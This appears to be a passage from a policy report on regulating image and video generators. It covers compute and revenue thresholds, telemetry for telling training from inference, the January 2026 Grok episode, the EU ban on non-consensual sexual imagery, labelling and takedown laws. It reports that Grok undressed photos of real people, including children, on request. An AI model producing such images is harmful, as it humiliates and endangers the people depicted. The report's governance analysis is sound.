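Illinois's SB 315 uses developer size, which is unrelated to the type of model. California also uses size, but only to impose additional duties on frontier model developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A law whose only test was revenue above $500 million would cover Z-Image, however cheap the model was to train, because Alibaba's revenue is far above that limit. It would probably exempt Recraft V3, because a much smaller company made it. A victim of a faked photograph would see no reason to treat the two models differently.

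There are good reasons to consider a company's size. A large company can afford lawyers and safety testers, and it usually has more users, so its mistakes reach more people. A revenue test also spares universities and start-ups from paperwork. But the test only determines which developers carry the burden, so if a law combines it with a compute threshold, the threshold still determines which of a large company's models are covered.

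The table applies each approach to five models, on the assumption that a developer offers each model in the relevant place and that the revenue test is applied on its own.

| Model | EU test, $10^{23}$ | Biological data, $10^{23}$ | Foundation model, $10^{26}$ | Revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Recraft V3 | Depends on its compute | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
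| Movie Gen, main model | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Movie Gen, upsampler | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| GPT-4o | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

None of the four columns separates the image and video generators from GPT-4o. The foundation-model test could separate them from a larger language model such as Grok-3, but only because of the $10^{26}$ threshold.

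### A threshold for image generators alone

A legislator could still write a new threshold that covers only models that generate images. Heim and Koessler write that a threshold for a single domain makes sense only if the risk grows with training compute and the threshold covers just a few developers.

Image generation fits the first condition poorly. More compute once made pictures visibly more convincing, but Z-Image already rivals much larger models. Once a fake is good enough to fool an employer or a voter, a better one does little additional damage. The harm then depends on who makes the picture, whom it shows and how many people see it, none of which changes with training compute. Video fits the condition somewhat better, because longer and sharper clips require more training compute, as Movie Gen's large clips show, and a convincing two-minute speech can probably do more harm than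 a two-second one.

The second condition is a problem because a threshold low enough to be sure of catching Z-Image corresponds to at most about $560,000 of computing, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of the kinds the EU covers above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and another 126 that might be. Most of these are presumably language models, so a threshold for image generators alone would catch fewer, but the number would grow as training became cheaper.

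A regulator may be able to manage a few dozen image companies for now, but a developer just below the threshold could offer nearly the same product, and the first condition would still fail. Biological models were a better candidate in 2023, since few of them had come near $10^{23}$ FLOP and it was plausible that more compute would make them more dangerous.

A threshold for video generators is easier to defend. Training with $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so a threshold at that level would exempt most small developers. It would cover Movie Gen but not ContentV, whose training took less than a tenth as much compute. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a small video model has to be before its fakes convince people, and developers have been quickly lowering the cost of training a model that good.

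### When one model produces both text and images

All of these definitions are harder to apply when the same weights generate text and images. The EU's test avoids part of the difficulty because a model only has to be able to generate one of the listed outputs. GPT-4o qualifies through its text alone, so adding image generation in 2025 didn't change its category. The duties also apply to the whole model, and its developer can't divide the training compute between text and images.

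This works because the EU wants both kinds of model in the same category. Suppose a legislator wanted to cover image generators and exempt chatbots. If the law applied to any model that can generate images, it would cover GPT-4o, including everything it does with text. If the law applied only to models that mainly generate images, GPT-4o would probably be exempt, because most people use it to write, even though its images can be just as deceptive. A company that sold both products could then avoid the law by merging its image generator into its chatbot.

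A product made of several parts could be counted as one model or as several. For example, a hypothetical product like GLM-Image could have a language part that took $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and a diffusion part that took $6 \times 10^{22}$. Neither part alone would reach the EU's $10^{23}$ threshold, but their total of $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ would exceed it. The European Commission says it interprets "model" broadly, which suggests that it might add them up, but its examples don't include such a case.

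The legislator could instead attach duties to what the model does for a particular user. OpenAI would then have to meet the image rules when GPT-4o draws a picture, but not when it writes a letter. The same rules would apply to GPT-4o and Z-Image, however their developers had trained them. The legislator would also not need a compute threshold to decide which pictures the law covers, since a fake from a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP can do the same harm as one from GPT-4o.

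## Identifying a workload from outside

Suppose a government limited the size of AI data centres but exempted any that only generated images. An owner could claim the exemption for 10,000 H100s, but an official looking at the racks would see the same chips that run chatbots. BIS's exemption for recommender systems already creates this problem, as would the exceptions in MIRI's draft treaty. Such exemptions therefore depend on how much a cloud provider or inspector can learn about a workload (the job the chips are doing) without reading the customer's code or data.

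### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. Together these numbers put a ceiling on the amount of computing. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for ten days, the chips can do at most

$$1{,}000 \times 864{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. The provider can be sure that this job alone didn't reach the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, whatever the customer was doing. The ceiling says much less about a very large cluster. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could pass California's $10^{26}$ threshold in 12 days, but they could also spend those days answering users' questions.

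Power draw helps to distinguish training a model from serving it to users. In training, all the chips on a job calculate corrections to the model, exchange them and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, in which power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. A chatbot's power draw has no such steady rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes GPUs shifting rapidly between high-power prefill, lower-power decode and idling.

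Network traffic is another clue. Chips that train a model together exchange data at every step, whereas separate copies of a chatbot exchange little. Traffic to users could also help distinguish images from text. A 500-token answer takes up about 2,000 bytes, while a 1,024-pixel picture takes up 3.1 million bytes before compression and usually hundreds of thousands after it. The provider could notice this difference even if the customer encrypted everything. But output size doesn't help during training, and a product like GPT-4o sends both text and images.

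Utilisation counters show how busy a chip's arithmetic units and memory are. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) explains how to use the roofline model to label each reading as limited by arithmetic or by memory, and to sort jobs by their mix of labels. A server limited mostly by memory is probably generating text with an ordinary language model, but one limited by arithmetic could be doing nearly any other kind of work, including training.

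| Signal | Size of the job | Training or inference | Image or language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Ceiling on FLOP | Little | Nothing |
| Power draw | Weak evidence | A steady rhythm suggests training | Untested |
| Traffic between chips | How many chips work together | Regular exchanges suggest training | Little |
| Traffic to users | How busy a service is | Heavy traffic suggests inference | Large outputs suggest images or video |
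| Utilisation | How much of the rented capacity the job used | Some evidence | Waiting for memory suggests a language model |

### Experiments on real and simulated clusters

In 2022, researchers at MIT set a public challenge to use a computer's sensor readings to identify the neural network it was training. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) included records of 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 GPUs. The jobs fell into 26 classes, including nine versions of U-Net and two language models, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. For each GPU, the challenge provided 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors covering activity, memory, temperature and power.

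The best of the researchers' own methods picked the right class 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It reduced each minute of readings to 28 numbers that recorded how much each sensor varied and which sensors varied together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then chose the class. On the first minute of each job, none of their methods did better than about 83%, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model.

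This result is encouraging but narrow. None of the jobs trained a diffusion model, although the U-Nets resemble the networks in older image generators. BERT analyses text instead of writing it. The method can choose only among the 26 classes it has learned, so it would give readings from Z-Image one of those labels. Many jobs also ran on several GPUs and produced several sets of readings. If sets from one job appeared in both the training and test data, the 93% would be too high.

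Researchers have since concentrated on detecting whether a GPU is training a model at all, which matters more for compute thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They read nine of the GPU's built-in counters once a second, and a random forest classified 30-second stretches as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. Energy use partly explains this result, since training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it.

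The method mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a regulator checked one inference chip every 30 seconds at that error rate, it would get about 88 false alarms a day. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

Another drawback of built-in counters is that the operator's own software reads them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the optimiser applied the corrections, probably because memory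 bandwidth limits this step. They tested only one H200, though, and other chips may behave differently.

An inspector may not be able to get that close to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Their software detects the rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, for example when one overheated GPU delays the others. It detected at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no such run. When they combined a whole day's recordings, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The meter would need only two readings a second.

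All of these figures come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of the simulation from an existing model based on published measurements, but they wrote the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real data. Their software detects a rhythm in power use, which doesn't always come from training. They note that servers that do only prefill, or that work through a large batch of requests, may produce a similar rhythm. A large image service working through a queue might too.

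### Has anyone separated diffusion from language transformers?

No published study appears to have tested this. The experiments above contain almost no diffusion models.

| Study | Classes | Diffusion models in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 26 neural networks, all in training | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training, everything else | SDXL, among the inference runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference, non-AI work | None |
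| Kimpson and colleagues | Large training run, no large training run | None, since the data are simulated |

Rahman and Tajdari's method only had to label SDXL, an open image generator, as "not training", the same label it gave to chatbots and cryptocurrency mining. They also describe a system, WAVE, that sorts inference jobs into families with 87 to 93% accuracy. WAVE's measurements are so detailed that jobs take at least 13 times as long, which would rule it out for routine monitoring.

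The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study done to help plan power supplies. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded an H100 cluster's power ten times a second while it fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 70B and while it trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. The graphs look clearly different. On 64 GPUs, power for the image model swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, a wider range than for the language model.

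However, many of the swings came from the benchmark pausing training to test the image model by having it generate pictures. A developer who tested less often would get a different graph. Stable Diffusion 2 also uses the older U-Net design, and fine-tuning one model is a different job from training another. Vercellino and colleagues didn't test whether software could sort the recordings.

Training is probably the harder case, because the signs researchers have found come from steps that both kinds of model need. Movie Gen's chips also had to calculate, exchange and apply corrections. The steps may differ in length, however. Kimpson and colleagues looked for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, whereas the HunyuanVideo step that Yu and colleagues timed took 58.6 seconds, or 0.017 cycles per second. An inspector may need to look for slower rhythms to find video training. But a slow rhythm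 wouldn't prove that the model makes videos, because step length also depends on the size of the model and the number of chips.

Finished models are probably easier to tell apart. Z-Image's base model takes at least five seconds to make a picture on an H100, and all of its passes are the same size. Its power draw should therefore stay high and fairly even, while a chatbot's rises and falls with prefill and decode. A researcher could test this by comparing the power draw of Z-Image and a language model of similar size on the same chips. A fair test would include long prompts, DiffusionGemma and an image generator like Parti, because each is likely to look like the other kind of model.

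Even a method that passed would be hard to apply to mixed products, since Z-Image and BAGEL both use a language model to make pictures. The inspector would have to decide how much text generation an "image-only" data centre could do.

### Proposals that rely on outside signals

The main proposals for monitoring compute don't require anyone to tell image models from language models, which may be why nobody has tested whether it can be done. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, gives the companies a bigger role and considers whether they could verify a customer's identity, classify its workloads and add up the compute it used. A provider that did all three could report that a named company had probably trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider wouldn't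 know whether the result was a chatbot or a video generator, but the regulator could ask the company.

A cloud provider checking a customer can trust the machines' counters because it controls the machines, but a regulator checking the provider can't. Rahman and Tajdari say the regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a signed channel to send them through, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Their accuracy figures assume that these safeguards are in place.

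Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs also relies on the chips. As Kimpson and colleagues describe it, the chips would log their activity for inspectors to analyse later. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and others set out six layers of verification for international agreements, and the methods they discuss include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. An employee can say whether the company is training an image generator, which no tested sensor can detect.

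Rahman and Tajdari suggest going further, with chips that would recognise a restricted kind of work and automatically run it more slowly. Such a chip could in principle slow down language models but not image generators. For now it could only slow down training, because that is what the software can recognise.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from compute spent on answers and the two kinds of work become more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because much of the training time is spent generating answers. The amount of computation is also hard to measure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation a cluster could have done. Operators may also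 have reason to disguise a workload, which would make any of these signals less reliable.

### Observation, declaration and inspection

Observation from outside exposes the least information, but it can still reveal details of a model. The counters that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no weights, training data or user messages. Yet Tang and colleagues could often tell from a minute of similar readings which version of a network was running. *Energon* (2025) reports that a GPU's power readings reflect the number of layers in a transformer, which a competitor would like to know about an unreleased model.

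Regulators could lessen this drawback by using the coarsest instrument that works. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, and a meter for the whole building would give one number for thousands of chips. An outside probe still requires access to the building, and probably a continuing presence there.

A simpler method is for the operator to declare what its chips run, for example that 500 run Z-Image and another 500 run a chatbot. This would reveal something about its business but nothing about how the models work. The regulator would learn which kinds of model are running, which it can't determine from the sensors, but it would have to trust the operator's declaration.

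Outside readings could help here, because checking a claim is easier than identifying an unknown model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes software that learns only what the declared work looks like, so it needs no examples of forbidden work, and flags any readings that don't match. An inspector could record Z-Image running on a test machine and compare the recording with readings from the chips in the data centre, though a new version of the model might require a new recording. The AI workloads in the study were all small transformers of the kind that language models use, so nobody knows how well this would work for an image generator.

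Inspecting the code and weights gives the surest answer, since the inspector can run the model and see what it produces. With a model like HunyuanImage-3.0, the inspector would also have to check the configuration file. How much confidentiality the operator loses depends on the model. Anyone can download Z-Image-Turbo, so an inspector could compare the files on the server with the public ones and learn almost nothing new. The developer of a closed model would be showing the inspector its most valuable secret, and would probably insist that the inspection happen on its premises and that no copy leave them.

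## Rules on outputs and uses

Images and text are easy to tell apart, even though an inspector may not be able to distinguish an image generator from a chatbot by its power draw. A government can therefore regulate what a system produces, or how people use it, without mentioning chips, training or model design.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is part of his social network X. It answers questions, writes code, and makes and edits pictures. Mike Masnick recounts on the website Techdirt that around the end of 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of others, including children, to show them undressed or in bikinis, and that Grok often did so in public.

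On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to the Turkish report *İki ülke Grok'a erişimi engelledi* (Ekonomim). A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that xAI had merely turned a feature for making illegal images into a premium service, according to the Cypriot report *Σκάνδαλο Grok* (Politis).

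Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had decided that X and xAI relied too heavily on users to report abuse, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI blocked in two countries after sexual image scandal*. The Philippines then blocked Grok too. Other authorities opened investigations but did not block it.

| Who acted | Measure | What it affected |
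|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Temporary blocks on Grok | Text and images |
| Three US senators | A request that Apple and Google remove Grok from their app stores | Text and images, had the companies agreed |
| xAI | Image generation on X for subscribers only | Images |
| Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator), Ireland's data protection authority and the EU | Investigations into the sexualised images | Nothing immediately |

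The blocks were too broad. Someone in Jakarta who used Grok only to practise English lost access to it for about three weeks because other people had used it to digitally undress strangers.

Officials had few ways to restrict only the images. A country usually blocks a service by ordering internet providers not to connect customers to its address. Because the traffic is encrypted, a provider generally can't see whether a customer has asked for text or an image. xAI could tell the two apart, as its subscriber limit showed, so restricting only images depended on the company's cooperation. If a separate, image-only website had generated the pictures, blocking it would not have affected text.

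The blocks on Grok gave governments bargaining power. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X promised in writing to prevent misuse, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia received similar promises, and xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude pornography from the local version.

It is less clear how well the promises worked. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on xAI's platform. Hosting an image is different from generating a new one, though the difference may not matter to the victim.

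A rule about model design might not have covered Grok. When xAI introduced Grok's image generator, Aurora, in December 2024, it described a network that predicts the next token in a mixture of text and image data. If Grok still generated images that way a year later, a law on diffusion models would not have applied to it.

### The EU's ban on sexual imagery

The outcry over Grok led the EU to add a ban to its AI Act. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include one, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure.

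Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that puts a system on the market breaks the ban in either of these situations:

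- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent misuse and correct it.

Safeguards can include removing certain pictures from the training data, refusing prompts, and checking each picture before the user sees it. The examples below apply the ban's text to several kinds of system.

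| System | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A website that undresses photographs of real people once the user ticks a consent box | Illegal, because a tick doesn't show that the person in the photograph agreed |
| A chatbot that can make pictures but reliably refuses such requests | Legal |
| A chatbot that can make pictures and usually complies | Illegal |
| A language model that writes a sexual story about a real person | Apparently outside the ban |
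| An upscaler that sharpens an existing nude photograph | Outside, because it doesn't expose any more of the body |
| A shop's virtual fitting room that shows a customer in a dress | Outside, because it doesn't show intimate parts |

The ban separates text from images, though it groups audio with images. Its list doesn't include text, and a written story is hard to describe as a realistic depiction of someone's body or voice. The part on child sexual abuse relies on an older directive that defines the material as visual or as a live performance. A chatbot's provider may have to refuse some written prompts, but only to keep the chatbot from making banned images.

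The ban also covers face-swapping models whose purpose is to make nude pictures of people without their consent, even though such models are probably too narrow to count as general-purpose under EU rules.

However, many of the pictures that caused the outcry would probably still be legal under the ban. The amending regulation's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. One of Grok's images showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The ban also applies only if the victim is identifiable. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital-rights advocate, argues in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* that this requirement makes protection harder to obtain.

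The ban also applies to users who set out to make the prohibited material with a system. But the AI Act's term for a user, "deployer", excludes anyone acting in a purely personal capacity. A pupil at home who uses AI to make a fake nude from a photograph of a classmate therefore seems to fall outside the ban, and prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law.

Downloadable models are harder to classify. The ban covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so Alibaba could argue that Z-Image's weights, without an interface, are not a system. But the preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrections are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. A website that builds a nudification service on Z-Image couldn't make Alibaba's argument.

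### The first days of the ban

On the day the ban began to apply, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites could still be reached from at least two EU countries. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites. Eight removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box in which users confirmed that they had consent.

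The woman in the test picture doesn't exist, so those outputs were not illegal under the ban, but the sites apparently didn't check whether she was real. The prospect of a fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, hadn't persuaded most of these sites to leave by the first day. An audit from that day can't show how well the ban will work after a year of enforcement.

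Enforcement may be weakest for sites that exist only to make these pictures. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large platforms such as X. National authorities normally supervise small sites that use someone else's model. UA.News, citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed an authority and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

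The European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta, through which people find such apps, what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. It did so on the first day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An app store can remove a nudification app without affecting a chatbot, but removing Grok would have the same problem as blocking it. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for applying the ban.

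### Labels for synthetic content

Some laws allow the output but require a label. Under the AI Act, providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic content, and the same duty covers text, images, audio and video. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December.

The Act places a separate duty on those who publish the content, and this duty is less strict for text. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as deceptive images, audio or video. They must disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

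California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio. They must also let users add a visible label and offer a free tool for detecting content made by their systems. None of these requirements apply to text, so a company like OpenAI has to mark a picture that its chatbot generates but not a letter. The state postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

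China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add hidden marks to the file's metadata and, for many services, labels that people can see or hear. The form of the label varies with the medium. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden marks.

California had a technical reason for leaving text out, whether or not legislators considered it. A 1,024-pixel picture has over a million pixels in which to hide a faint pattern, while a paragraph has only its words. One method uses a secret key to select half of the vocabulary at each position and makes the model slightly favour that half. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the selected half. If 140 do, the excess in standard deviations is

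$$\frac{140 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 5.7,$$

which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-token reply with the same bias, 14 tokens would come from the selected half instead of 10. Ordinary writing would reach that count about one time in seventeen, so the detector couldn't conclude much. Rewording a longer text also weakens the signal.

Labels would have done little for Grok's victims. Grok posted many of the pictures under its own name, so people already knew they were artificial. A label helps when the harm comes from deception, such as a faked speech before an election, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude photograph of her is humiliated even if they know it is fake.

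### Removal after publication

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or face action by the Federal Trade Commission.

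The law covers pictures and video, however they were made, but not text. The police and the platform don't have to work out which model someone used. But the law doesn't restrict the toolmaker. A nudification site that sends a picture only to the customer hasn't published anything, and the victim can't ask for the picture to be removed until she finds it. By then, other people may have saved copies. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU ban, contrasts this approach with the ban in The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, where he says the EU is now "stopping it at source".

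| Rule | Does it separate images from text? | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual imagery | Yes, but it groups audio with images | Before release, and when someone uses the system |
| EU marking duty | No | When the system generates the content |
| EU disclosure duty | Partly, with lighter treatment for text | When someone publishes the content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes, but it groups audio with images | When the system generates the content |
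| China's labelling measures | No | At generation and at upload |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | At publication, and after the victim's request |

None of these rules separates diffusion models from language models, and none needs to, because the harm doesn't depend on the method.

### What output rules miss

An output rule can prevent harm only if someone other than the user controls the system. The EU ban, for example, requires providers to build in safeguards. When people run a downloaded model at home, no company can refuse their prompts, and someone with a little technical skill can remove the code that adds a mark. The authorities can then act only if the user shares the picture or the police find it. Masnick reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. When someone uses an offline model, no company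 is monitoring the system and able to make such a report.

Output rules can also burden lawful users. If a service made ten million pictures a day and its filter wrongly blocked one lawful picture in a thousand, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests every day, perhaps for swimwear advertisements or medical drawings. A stricter filter would stop more abuse but refuse more harmless requests. The burden falls mostly on people who make pictures, and a chatbot's provider can leave its answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

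Some dangers aren't visible in any single output. Someone planning to break into a hospital's network might ask a language model for a program that lists the computers on a network, another that tries passwords and a third that copies files. A system administrator could have honest reasons to ask for each. A rule banning all such programs would burden many programmers, and a rule banning only those meant for attacks would require knowing the user's intention. If a model carries out the attack itself through other software, a person may have no output to inspect until the damage is done.

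Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that output rules and compute rules address different harms. A threshold identifies the developers most likely to have a model that can plan a cyberattack, and a law can then require them to test and secure it before release. It doesn't matter that a threshold misses nudification tools that take little compute, because it was never a sensible way to find them, any more than a law on intimate images is a sensible way to find language models that can plan cyberattacks.

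This reply is convincing for harms at either extreme. Making a harmful fake nude photograph doesn't require an unusually capable model, and the file itself is evidence of what happened. Help with a sophisticated attack depends much more on the model's abilities, and each answer may look innocent. Grok raises both concerns. Grok-3's training compute is above every threshold in the EU and California, but the safety tests required above those thresholds mainly cover catastrophic risks, so xAI could have passed all of them and still let users make fake nude images of strangers.

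Even together, the two approaches do not fully cover ordinary fraud. A small language model far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk can write a scam email that may look just like one a person wrote.
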